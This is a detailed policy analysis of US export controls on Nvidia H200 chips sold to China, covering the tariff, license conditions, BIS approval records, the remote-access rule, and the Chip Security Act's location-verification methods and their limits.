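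This makes Huang's reported warning difficult to take literally. But the margin is a company-wide average, and the H200's may be lower. The warning makes more sense if chips for China take up scarce manufacturing capacity. CNAS notes that TSMC uses the same manufacturing process for the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips, and that TSMC's chief executive described its advanced capacity as "about three times short" of demand. Nvidia may not find a smaller profit on the H200 worthwhile if it can use that capacity for a chip it can sell in the United States without paying the duty.

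### Has the duty reduced sales?

So far, changes in H200 sales have had more to do with factors other than the 25 percent duty. In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that "very few" shipments had taken place and called the quantity "trivial," according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. By then, the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese companies as buyers. Sales reached $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended in October, with the same duty in force. Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-center chips in China in its outlook for the following quarter.

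A constant charge cannot explain changes that large. Beijing's pressure on companies not to buy is a more likely cause of the slow start. The charge may still have reduced sales, since some customers might have bought more chips at $30,000 than at $37,500. Beijing's intervention makes it almost impossible to tell how many they would have bought without the charge, and so to measure its effect.

Approvals have far exceeded sales. BIS had licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for Chinese companies, according to files that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026. At the illustrative price of $30,000, sales of $2.4 billion would amount to 80,000 chips, or about 14 percent of the number licensed.

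### The government's interest in volume

Because the charge is a percentage, the government earns more when Nvidia sells more. If the company shipped all 580,000 chips at a customs value of $30,000 each, the duty would be $4.35 billion. Refusing a license for 100,000 of them would cost the government $750 million. Under a verification condition, approving those chips would instead mean the government had 100,000 more to track.

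A percentage charge also brings in more from expensive chips, which tend to be more powerful. At 25 percent, a $50,000 chip would yield $12,500. Huang has said Nvidia would pay 25 percent on Blackwell, so the government knows it could collect the money if it relaxed the controls again. Even among the chips BIS will now consider, the duty gives the government a reason to prefer sales of the H200 to sales of the weaker H100, on which it earns nothing.

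How much this affects decisions is uncertain. BIS does not keep the money, so its reviewers have no direct financial reason to approve applications. The $955 million is also small for the federal government, which spends that much in about an hour. The incentive is probably stronger for a president who negotiated the rate himself and presented the payment as a gain for the country.

Wyden and Neal accuse the Commerce Department of "a profound lack of due diligence" in approving H200 buyers, some of which had no physical presence at their listed addresses. Either an interest in revenue or the staff shortage at BIS could lead to careless approvals. The duty gives the government a reason to approve more sales but does not provide BIS with more staff to review them.

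## The security terms in the H200 licenses

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, which brings China-bound H200s into the United States for testing, also attaches security terms to the sales. To get case-by-case review, a company must certify a list of facts about its chips, its American sales and its Chinese buyer, or commit to submitting that certification before export. Otherwise, officials apply the old presumption of denial.

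The seller or the buyer supplies most of the facts. BIS says it "will routinely confirm" the relevant facts using "any methods it deems appropriate," but the rule does not specify a method or require a buyer to admit inspectors.

| Term | Who vouches for it | Who can check it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance limits | Exporter | An independent American laboratory, on sample chips | The exporter cannot ship without the laboratory's certificate |
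| Independent testing | Laboratory | BIS | BIS can disqualify the laboratory, which suspends case-by-case review for exporters that use it |
| Supply for American buyers | Exporter, with supporting data | BIS, from order books and manufacturing contracts | Loss of the license; penalties for a false statement |
| Cap at half of American sales | Exporter, with sales figures | BIS, from sales and export records | Loss of the license; penalties for a false statement |
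| No military or blacklisted users | Exporter | BIS, if it has intelligence or access to the site | Loss of the license; penalties, depending on what the exporter knew |
| Customer screening and physical security | Buyer, through the exporter | BIS, if it has access to the site | BIS can stop further shipments |
| Disclosure of remote users | Buyer, through the exporter | BIS, if it has access to the buyer's records | BIS can stop further shipments |

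The rule has few penalties of its own, so most breaches fall under ECRA's. The act lets BIS fine a violator up to about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a sale of 10,000 chips at the illustrative price of $30,000 each, the maximum would be $600 million. A fine that large gives an American exporter good reason not to lie about its own sales, but it does much less to deter a Chinese buyer from giving Nvidia a false description of its customers, which Nvidia then passes on in good faith.

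### Performance limits and the laboratory test

An exporter must report a chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, built-in memory capacity and peak power use, and explain any change in the specifications since launch. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This stops a company from designing a new chip to fit just under the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20.

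A laboratory then tests a sample that it chooses from each shipment. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, and it may not hold a stake in any company involved in the sale or gain anything from the export beyond its testing fee. *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, a law firm alert by Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), describes outside laboratories as a relatively new feature of export licensing. In their view, BIS had not been satisfied with exporters' self-certifications.

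The testing requirement is the best-enforced of the terms, because an independent laboratory examines the chip while the government can still stop the shipment. But it guards against a fairly unlikely problem, that Nvidia or AMD would secretly ship a faster chip than it had declared. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that the test would verify each product's "performance and security." The rule itself requires the laboratory to confirm technical specifications such as speed and memory, but not to check whether the chip can report its location or resist tampering.

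The test must also take place in the "customs territory of the United States." Customs law generally treats foreign trade zones as outside that territory, so this wording probably prevents exporters from using the zones to avoid the 25 percent duty.

### Supply for American buyers

The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips. A delay to an American order for Blackwells would count, even if American demand for H200s had been met. The exporter must also certify that making chips for China will not divert factory capacity from chips for American users.

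CNAS thought this condition "seems impossible to credibly meet." The H200 needs high-bandwidth memory, which was already scarce. SK Hynix, which controls about 60 percent of that market, had sold out through 2026, and Micron could supply only 50 to 66 percent of what its core customers wanted. Senator Elizabeth Warren welcomed the condition for the same reason. In a statement that Mortlock and colleagues quote, she said BIS would not approve a single H200 license for China if it applied the rule in good faith.

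BIS later approved hundreds of thousands of chips. Nvidia may have had a reasonable case for H200s it had already built, since a finished chip takes no further factory capacity, but the same assurance seems harder to justify for new production. BIS never specified what "supporting data" an exporter had to provide, as Mortlock and colleagues point out, so its reviewers could accept weak evidence. The condition also protects only American buyers, so a shipment to China could still delay an order from Japan or Germany.

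### The cap at half of American sales

The cap compares the computing power of a chip model exported to China and Macau with the computing power of the same model sold for use in the United States. The American figure runs from the first commercial shipment to the date of the license application:

total TPP exported to China ≤ 0.5 × total TPP sold for use in the United States

Every H200 has the same TPP, so for that model the cap is simply half the number of chips sold to American users. CNAS estimated that Nvidia had sold 2 million H200s, about 85 percent of them to American customers:

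2,000,000 × 0.85 = 1,700,000 chips in the United States

1,700,000 × 0.5 = 850,000 chips for China

Both inputs are rough. CNAS started from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100 and H200, and inferred the H200's share of those sales from its later launch. It based the 85 percent American share of H200 sales on where the world's AI computing power outside China was in early 2025. If that share were 75 percent, the cap would be 750,000 chips.

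Either number is large compared with China's own production. CNAS expected Chinese factories to make the equivalent of 390,000 H200s in 2026, so a cap of 850,000 would allow in more than twice a year's domestic output. The 390,000 figure averages two forecasts, one of which assumed more than twice as many chips as the other. The cap is cumulative, while Chinese factories produce more chips every year. American buyers have mostly moved on to newer models, so CNAS did not expect the cap to grow much.

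If BIS later raised the performance limits, however, each newly eligible model would have its own allowance, set at half of that model's American sales. This allowance would be very large for a model that American companies were buying heavily.

BIS can check the cap more easily than most of the other terms, because most of the records are in the United States. The phrase "for end use in the United States" is difficult to check, because Nvidia sells many chips through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Teter told the House committees that Nvidia typically knows who buys from those companies, but "not 100 per cent," according to AsiaOne. A server that an American company buys for a data center in another country should not count toward the cap, and Nvidia may not know where it went.

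### Screening customers and naming remote users

The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no military or blacklisted user will have remote access to them. To support this, the exporter obtains a description of how the buyer screens its customers and submits it to BIS with a description of the buyer's physical security.

The exporter must also list the buyer's intended cloud customers if they are in, or have a parent company from, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud provider, that would cover most potential users of the chips. The list could help American officials, who would otherwise know very little about who rents the chips. But it includes only the customers the buyer expects at the time of the application, and the rule does not set a schedule for updating it.

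Buyers that rent out computing power also face limits on sharing models trained on the chips. They may not transfer a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to any user not listed in the license unless BIS agrees. They also may not give a barred party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips. These limits matter because a military laboratory may not need the chips if it can get the finished model. They are also very hard to reconcile with the common practice in China of publishing model weights. Alibaba, for example, lets anyone download the weights of many of its models. Read literally, the rule would forbid it from publishing the weights of a model trained on licensed H200s.

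### How the license terms were drafted

Under Secretary Kessler wanted a single set of license terms for the H200, in addition to what the January rule requires in an application. He asked Nvidia to help work them out, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026). Teter testified that Kessler gave him proposed national security conditions in early 2026.

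Teter then sent drafts to Chinese customers and asked whether they could comply. AsiaOne names ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026) qualifies Baidu and Tencent with "perhaps." The customers proposed edits, which Teter combined into one position. At Kessler's request, he presented it on a call with several US agencies.

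The conditions were supposed to restrain the companies that were editing them, and the person who reported those companies' concerns to the government worked for the prospective seller. Regulators do often ask companies whether a proposed duty is practical, and a term that every buyer rejects will produce no sales and no information. It is unclear how many of the edits BIS accepted.

Representative Ro Khanna asked Teter about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some customer screening requirements only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Evans reports that Teter could not recall the final threshold but thought cloud companies might turn the terms down if their smaller customers faced closer scrutiny. At $30,000 per chip, $1 billion would buy about 33,000 H200s. If the $1 billion threshold applied to what a cloud customer spends on renting chips, as Teter's answer suggests, it would exempt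 almost all customers.

The Chinese companies also wanted Nvidia to use two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, to facilitate the sales. When the committees asked about reports that these firms might be fronts for smuggling, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His doubt is reasonable if the concern is China's total computing power, because an H200 adds the same amount whichever Chinese company owns it. But the license terms require screening customers and listing remote users, and there is little reason to do either if diversion within China is unimportant.

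### Approvals and shipments

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that BIS normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS had approved 879,868 of them, about 26 percent. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that this figure comes from a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026, which covers 21 applications.

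That is about 42,000 chips per approved application. Even a small agency should be able to examine 21 applications closely, so a staff shortage does not explain poor checks on the buyers very well. It better explains a failure to supervise nearly 880,000 chips after delivery. The congressional news site Legis1 reports that in July Kessler described BIS's enforcement unit as overburdened while defending a request for a $215 million budget increase.

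Kessler pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two of them said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. If these anonymous accounts are accurate, they weaken the case for relying on case-by-case review, because it depends on the judgment of the officials who carry it out.

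The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this "calls into question whether Commerce conducted any serious national security review."

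The Pentagon's list does not itself ban exports, and BIS uses its own definition of a military user. The Pentagon added some of the buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The exporter must still confirm that no military user will receive the chips or access them remotely, and a Pentagon finding that a buyer has military ties is a strong reason to doubt that confirmation.

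McGuire also described the chips as "sent to China," when they had only been approved. The records list them as "Approved, not shipped," according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that BIS's enforcement chief told Congress in February that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China. In July, Kessler put the number at "very few." Several large Chinese internet companies have since obtained about 10,000 H200s each, AsiaOne reports. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip to China, where the government was holding back import approvals.

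### Do the approvals fit the cap?

BIS licensed nearly 580,000 of Nvidia's H200s, about 68 percent of the 850,000 that CNAS estimated the cap would allow.

AMD's approvals are much harder to reconcile with it. If BIS approved 879,868 chips and nearly 580,000 of them were H200s, about 300,000 were something else. Suppose these were all MI325Xs, the AMD chip that the rule mentions by name. CNAS put AMD's total MI325X sales at the computing power of 97,000 H200s. The MI325X has a higher TPP, so that is a smaller number of chips:

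97,000 × 15,832 ÷ 20,800 ≈ 74,000 MI325Xs sold

74,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 31,000 MI325Xs for China

On these figures, BIS approved nearly ten times as many chips as the cap allows. AMD would need to have sold 600,000 chips in the United States for 300,000 to be within the limit, but CNAS's estimate implies that it sold about 63,000.

This problem is not visible in the overall total. CNAS calculated that the cap would let in the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s from both companies, and BIS approved just under 880,000 chips. But the cap applies to each model separately, so AMD cannot use Nvidia's unused allowance.

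Some of the 300,000 chips may be the weaker MI308s, to which BIS may not apply the January cap. The estimate of AMD's sales could also be far too low. Or BIS may have approved more chips than it meant to let AMD ship, since the cap limits exports, not approvals. BIS would then have to count the chips as they shipped. If none of these explanations is right, BIS went well beyond its own limit. CNAS had warned in January that the administration could do so, describing the rule as a statement of current policy "rather than a hard constraint."

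### After delivery

Teter told the committees that he did not know of any Nvidia checks inside China to confirm that authorized customers were using the H200s. When they asked whether Nvidia had verified all its shipments, he answered, "I don't think we have," according to AsiaOne. He also said that Nvidia's tracking software was not well suited to chips of the H200's generation. According to Evans, he could not recall whether the licenses required follow-up inspections, and he had not started any.

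Teter could speak only for Nvidia, and BIS might have run its own checks without telling the company. But he helped negotiate the terms and would probably have remembered any serious inspection program in them, because Nvidia would have needed its customers to cooperate.

This is less damaging because few chips have shipped. Tens of thousands of chips held by a few well-known companies are easier to track than 880,000. These early shipments would also have been a good opportunity to test an inspection routine before larger deliveries began.

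### Can anyone enforce the terms?

CNAS called the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable." Once a chip is in China, its owner can easily move it to another company. Shell companies can hide the real buyer from the start. CNAS gave the example of Sophgo, which US-sanctioned Huawei probably used as a front to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC.

Screening is also weak because it relies on companies such as Alibaba to report customers even when the Chinese Communist Party does not want them to. Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services. CNAS also cites CSET research that found nearly three-quarters of the organizations winning multiple AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

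The Commerce Department responded to criticism of the approvals by saying the January rule "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Nvidia described its approvals as "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes," according to AsiaOne. When BIS issued the rule, Kessler argued that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

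The requirements are additional, as the department says. Exporters must now hire a laboratory, compare their Chinese and American sales, and name their buyers' cloud customers. But BIS previously expected to refuse these sales, and on the evidence so far, the new requirements do not make up for the risk of sending China hundreds of thousands of chips that it would not otherwise have received.

CNAS slightly overstates its case with "almost entirely." BIS can enforce the laboratory test, and it could enforce the cap and the supply condition if it demanded good data, because it can obtain the exporter's records. These terms limit which chips go to China and how many. CNAS's criticism is convincing for the terms about who uses the chips, which depend on information from Chinese companies.

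### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The January rule kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers outside China. A Chinese company could get H200s for a site in China, where American inspectors have trouble gaining access, but would normally be refused them for a site in Malaysia. It could still rent chips in Malaysia from an owner that was not Chinese.

A new rule restricted such rentals starting November 19, 2026. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 758 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832) or 200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s.

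Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several linked sites. The rule also covers changes after delivery, so an operator that buys chips for European customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold may need a license. Operators that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." The rule also adds license requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for buyers headquartered in the United States.

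In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The arrangement suggests that other parts of the administration wanted tighter controls than BIS had been providing.

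The new rule only partly solves the problem of remote access. When a barred user in China tries to rent H200s from a licensed Chinese cloud provider, the main safeguard is still the provider's own screening. The US government has a better chance of checking on cloud providers outside China. In June 2025, for example, American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company under investigation over possible chip diversion, according to Evans.

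Even there, the license requirement depends on what the exporter or operator knows about the customers. The rule covers a Chinese company that rents through a Singapore subsidiary, because coverage is based on the ultimate parent, but someone has to find out who the parent is. The rule does not require chips or data centers to report who is using them. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how the rule combines linked data centers.

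## The Chip Security Act and location verification

The Chip Security Act would require checks on where chips are after delivery, which neither the H200 license terms nor the November rule on remote access requires. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to require inspections, signed attestations, signals from the chips or some other way of detecting diversion. Congressional leaders have agreed to add the bill to the annual defense bill.

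The act would apply to chips that the government licenses for China. But lawmakers' revisions have made it much better suited to catching smugglers who bring chips into China through other countries. Under the wording its sponsor proposed in June 2026, a licensed H200 could pass the required check even after its Chinese buyer had given it to someone else.

### How the bill changed

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025 with three fellow Republicans and four Democrats. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for every covered chip before it is sent to a foreign country or changes hands in one. It covers the export classifications for advanced AI chips and for computers that contain them. These include the H200 but probably not the H20, which is under the thresholds.

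The bill would also require license holders to tell BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was somewhere other than the location in the license application, or with a different user. They would also have to report tampering, including attempts to fake a chip's location.

The requirements loosened within months. A July 2025 House draft listed on-site audits and company certifications as acceptable security mechanisms, as well as signals from the chip. A version Huizenga submitted to the House in August extended the first deadline to a year.

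The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised bill 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post that calls for faster deadlines, quotes the bill's main provisions. The required mechanism must show whether a chip has been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern," but no longer has to establish where the chip is. The Commerce Department decides which method is acceptable.

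In June, Huizenga offered another revision as an amendment to the defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The amendment covers only chips for data centers and excludes central processors and network switches. The Commerce Department would first study the options and report to Congress within 210 days. The department could waive the requirements, after notifying Congress, if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage against foreign chipmakers.

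| | May 2025 bill | Committee version, March 2026 | Huizenga's amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the check must show | The chip's location | Whether the chip has illegally reached a destination of concern | Same as March |
| Accepted methods | Any mechanism that verifies location | Audits, attestations, signals or another method the department accepts | Same as March, but the department may vary them by region and company |
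| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Duty to report | License holders report credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Companies report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted | The department may require the same reports as in March |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
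| Adoption of stronger mechanisms | The department must require those it finds appropriate, within two more years | The department may require them, within two more years | Same as March |

The committee's March version is stricter than the original 2025 bill in one respect, because it requires a company to report when a check fails to account for a chip. The 2025 bill required a company to report only what it happened to learn, so a company that did not look would have nothing to report. Huizenga's amendment would leave the March version's reporting requirement to the Commerce Department's discretion.

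If Congress enacts the bill with the March deadlines in December 2026, the first requirement could take effect as late as December 2027 and stronger mechanisms as late as December 2030. By then, chips bought today would be near the end of their use in training leading models, which IFP puts at roughly four years. Rehman points out that the department could move faster than the deadlines require. But the first requirement applies to chips when they are exported, so it would probably not cover H200s that Nvidia ships before it takes effect.

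All three versions allow the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and current user, but none requires it. Rehman argues that the record should be mandatory, because it would help with enforcement now and could later help states verify a treaty. That seems right, because chips change hands and companies lose track of them, so officials could reconstruct only part of the record afterwards.

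### Would the act govern licensed sales to China?

On paper, the Chip Security Act's location verification requirement covers advanced chips sent to any foreign country, with no exception for those that BIS has licensed for China. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the committee version of the bill, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), treats the security mechanisms as requirements for obtaining or keeping a license. The office expects BIS to deny more licenses as a result.

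Much depends on what the mechanism has to detect. Suppose BIS licenses 10,000 H200s for an Alibaba data center in Beijing, and Alibaba passes 1,000 of them to a military contractor across the city. Under the 2025 bill, those chips would be at the wrong location and with the wrong user, and Nvidia would have to report the transfer if it found out.

Under the 2026 wording, the mechanism must detect illegal diversion to a "destination of concern." Huizenga's amendment defines this as a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country the Commerce Department names. Alibaba's chips entered China legally and never left. The transfer would break the license terms, but the act would not clearly require a mechanism that could detect it. Officials could argue that an illegal transfer inside China counts as diversion to a destination of concern, but the definition refers to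 countries, which better fits the narrower reading that diversion means moving chips into such a country.

The Commerce Department could still use the act to supervise sales to China. If it chose audits, inspectors would count the chips at the buyer's approved site and notice if 1,000 were missing. Huizenga's amendment would let the department set stricter requirements for China than for Malaysia and verify who owns an exported chip. But the department would not have to use these powers, and BIS can already attach such conditions to a license. BIS has approved nearly 880,000 chips for China, apparently without requiring inspections.

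Supporters mostly describe the act as a measure against smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) gives this as the act's purpose, although Mast also spoke of keeping chips out of "the hands of the Chinese military." Senator Warren, quoted in Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), said that chips leaving the United States should carry a tag "so we can tell what country it goes to." Such a tag would reveal an H200 smuggled from Malaysia into China, but not the Chinese military's use of an H200 sold legally to Alibaba.

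Lawmakers have addressed direct sales to China in separate provisions. In June 2026, Mast proposed an amendment that would require a license for chip exports to "countries of concern" (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The act could nevertheless strengthen the conditions on licensed sales. A Chinese company that can buy smuggled chips has less reason to accept inspections in return for legal ones. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes large-scale smuggling, and Huang acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. If location checks made smuggling harder, Chinese buyers would depend more on BIS licenses, and BIS could ask for more in return.

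### How a signal shows where a chip is

One of the methods in the 2026 versions is "ping-based" location verification, which uses the time a chip takes to answer a message. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a system built around landmark servers, which are computers at known locations that the verifier trusts. A check would work like this:

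1. During manufacturing, the chip receives a secret cryptographic key. The verifier holds a matching public key, which can confirm the chip's signature but cannot produce it.
2. A landmark server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends back the result.
4. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
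5. The verifier converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The owner cannot prepare a reply in advance because the challenge is random. The signature prevents the owner from using another device near the server to reply in the chip's place.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second. The message has to reach the chip and return, so the distance is half of what light could cover in the time:

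maximum distance = round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds:

0.010 seconds × 200,000 kilometers per second ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers

The chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance because cables rarely run in a straight line, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. If these take up 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 kilometers away. But the verifier cannot safely subtract those 4 milliseconds, because an owner with faster equipment could use the allowance to make a chip appear closer than it is.

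An owner can always make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but making it look closer would require a faster signal. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometers per second, so an owner with a long chain of radio links could keep the chip beyond the limit calculated for fiber. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed, which raises the limit for a 10-millisecond reply to 1,500 kilometers.

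That is precise enough to rule out mainland China in some cases. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,500 kilometers from the nearest part of mainland China, so a chip that answers a server there within 10 milliseconds is not in mainland China. The same response time to a server in Seoul would not rule out mainland China, because Beijing is only about 950 kilometers away. A reply within 2 milliseconds would, because it would put the chip within 200 kilometers of Seoul, or within 300 kilometers if the signal traveled at radio speed.

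The verifier therefore needs servers close to the approved data centers. It can also combine measurements from several servers. Each reply places the chip within a circle around one server, so the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

### What the signal cannot show

The method is much less useful for distinguishing between two sites in the same Chinese city. To confirm that a chip is within 20 kilometers of a server, the verifier would need a reply within 0.2 milliseconds, including delays from signing and network equipment. It would also need a trusted server in that city, which would be hard to arrange when Beijing objects to American tracking of chips.

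Even perfectly accurate location data would not show who is using a chip or for what. Alibaba could sell a data center to another company without moving the chips, or rent them over a network to a military laboratory, and their replies to the landmark server would stay the same. The replies would also be the same whether a chip was training a shopping assistant or helping to design a missile.

Chips that are in transit, in storage or disconnected do not respond to location checks, so the method offers little visibility during shipping and warehousing, as Avellar and Grunewald note. Smugglers could also run chips offline, since a cluster can train a model without an internet connection. The verifier would see only that the chips had stopped responding, which could also mean that they had broken down or been switched off by their owner.

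The response to missing replies therefore matters as much as the signal itself. If a company can ignore them, a smuggler can evade verification by unplugging the network cable. The March version would address this by requiring companies to report such failures, while allowing reasonable time for repairs. BIS could then ask the owner to produce the chips, and refuse further licenses if the owner could not.

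The system also depends on each chip's key staying secret. Someone who extracted a key could load it into another device at the approved site, and that device could then respond in place of the chip after the chip had been moved to China. This would probably be difficult for thousands of chips, each with its own key, but a flaw in the design could make it much easier.

### Inspections, returns and attestations

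Avellar and Grunewald compare ten verification methods that they think could be ready in about a year. They rate the delay-based signal as highly effective, and as noninvasive because nobody has to enter a data center. They also rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but costly and invasive. They recommend using signals for continuous monitoring and saving inspections for risky exports or suspicious results.

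A 2026 criminal case shows how an owner might deceive an inspector. US prosecutors charged three men connected to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme involved non-working replicas of servers already sent to China, complete with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection. An inspector who also tested the equipment would have a much better chance of catching the substitution, because a replica that passes a visual check still cannot sign a challenge.

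Rehman objects that the committee version calls only for "periodic" audits. An owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can hide evidence, so she wants random or short-notice visits as well. Under the act, the Commerce Department could require these, but it could also accept an annual visit on a date the owner knows in advance.

Another method that Avellar and Grunewald rate as highly effective is the random return request. The verifier picks serial numbers at random and tells the user to send those chips back at short notice. Suppose a buyer has diverted 10 percent of its chips. If the verifier asks for 20, the chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is:

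1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88 percent

Return requests may be the most promising option for licensed sales to China. They do not require American inspectors to enter the country, and they work even if a chip cannot report its location. The buyer could refuse, or Chinese authorities could hold the chips at the border, but BIS would then have a clear reason to stop further shipments. The department could probably accept return requests under the act, because the act's list of mechanisms allows other methods that provide "significant confidence."

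Attestations are less promising for chips in China. Huizenga's amendment would let an American company or its subsidiary attest that all its chips are accounted for, provided it keeps secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. That arrangement suits an American cloud company with a data center in Malaysia. For H200s in an Alibaba data center, the Commerce Department would have to decide that Alibaba, or some other company at the site, was reliable enough to sign the attestation. This would resemble the current license terms, under which BIS relies on what Chinese buyers report about themselves.

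The Congressional Budget Office expects BIS to need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That is about 1.3 percent of the $955 million that Taylor found in duties on H200-class chips. These employees would write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. The office does not mention a team of inspectors, so exporters or outside auditors would presumably carry out most of the checks. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to accredit private auditors for this, but no accreditation system exists yet.

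### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can already track processors for US government audits, and customers have enrolled more than 100,000 chips. That is a small share of the chips in use, since 100,000 is a little over 2 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of Nvidia's Hopper sales.

Faisal reports that on November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States, which specialize in renting out AI chips, to adopt the software. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that American officials inspected over possible diversion, is a neocloud. The requirement therefore applies to companies that could plausibly be used for smuggling.

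The software would be much less effective on the H200s that the government licenses for China because, as Teter testified, it is not well suited to that generation. The new requirement also may not cover Alibaba and Tencent, even for chips that work well with the software, because they are far larger and more varied businesses than a typical neocloud.

A requirement in Nvidia's contracts also has limited reach. According to Avellar and Grunewald, many chips pass through server makers, distributors and a large number of small resellers around the world. A smuggler who buys from a reseller has no contract with Nvidia. Because the policy is Nvidia's own, the company could also change it without asking BIS.

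### Can companies do what the act requires?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But in November, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and original cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this."

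Foster's account alone would be weak evidence, because he is promoting the bill and said Nvidia never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But its announcement about Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later makes his account more believable. Nvidia evidently thinks some form of tracking is practical, since it requires its customers to run tracking software for government audits.

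The association is right that location signals are untested for export enforcement. Avellar and Grunewald also call the method novel, but they think companies could introduce it within about a year using security features that chips already have. Nvidia may find this easier than some of the association's other members. It can probably make newer chips answer a challenge, but nobody has shown how often the system would raise false alarms across millions of chips, or how well it would resist a determined smuggler.

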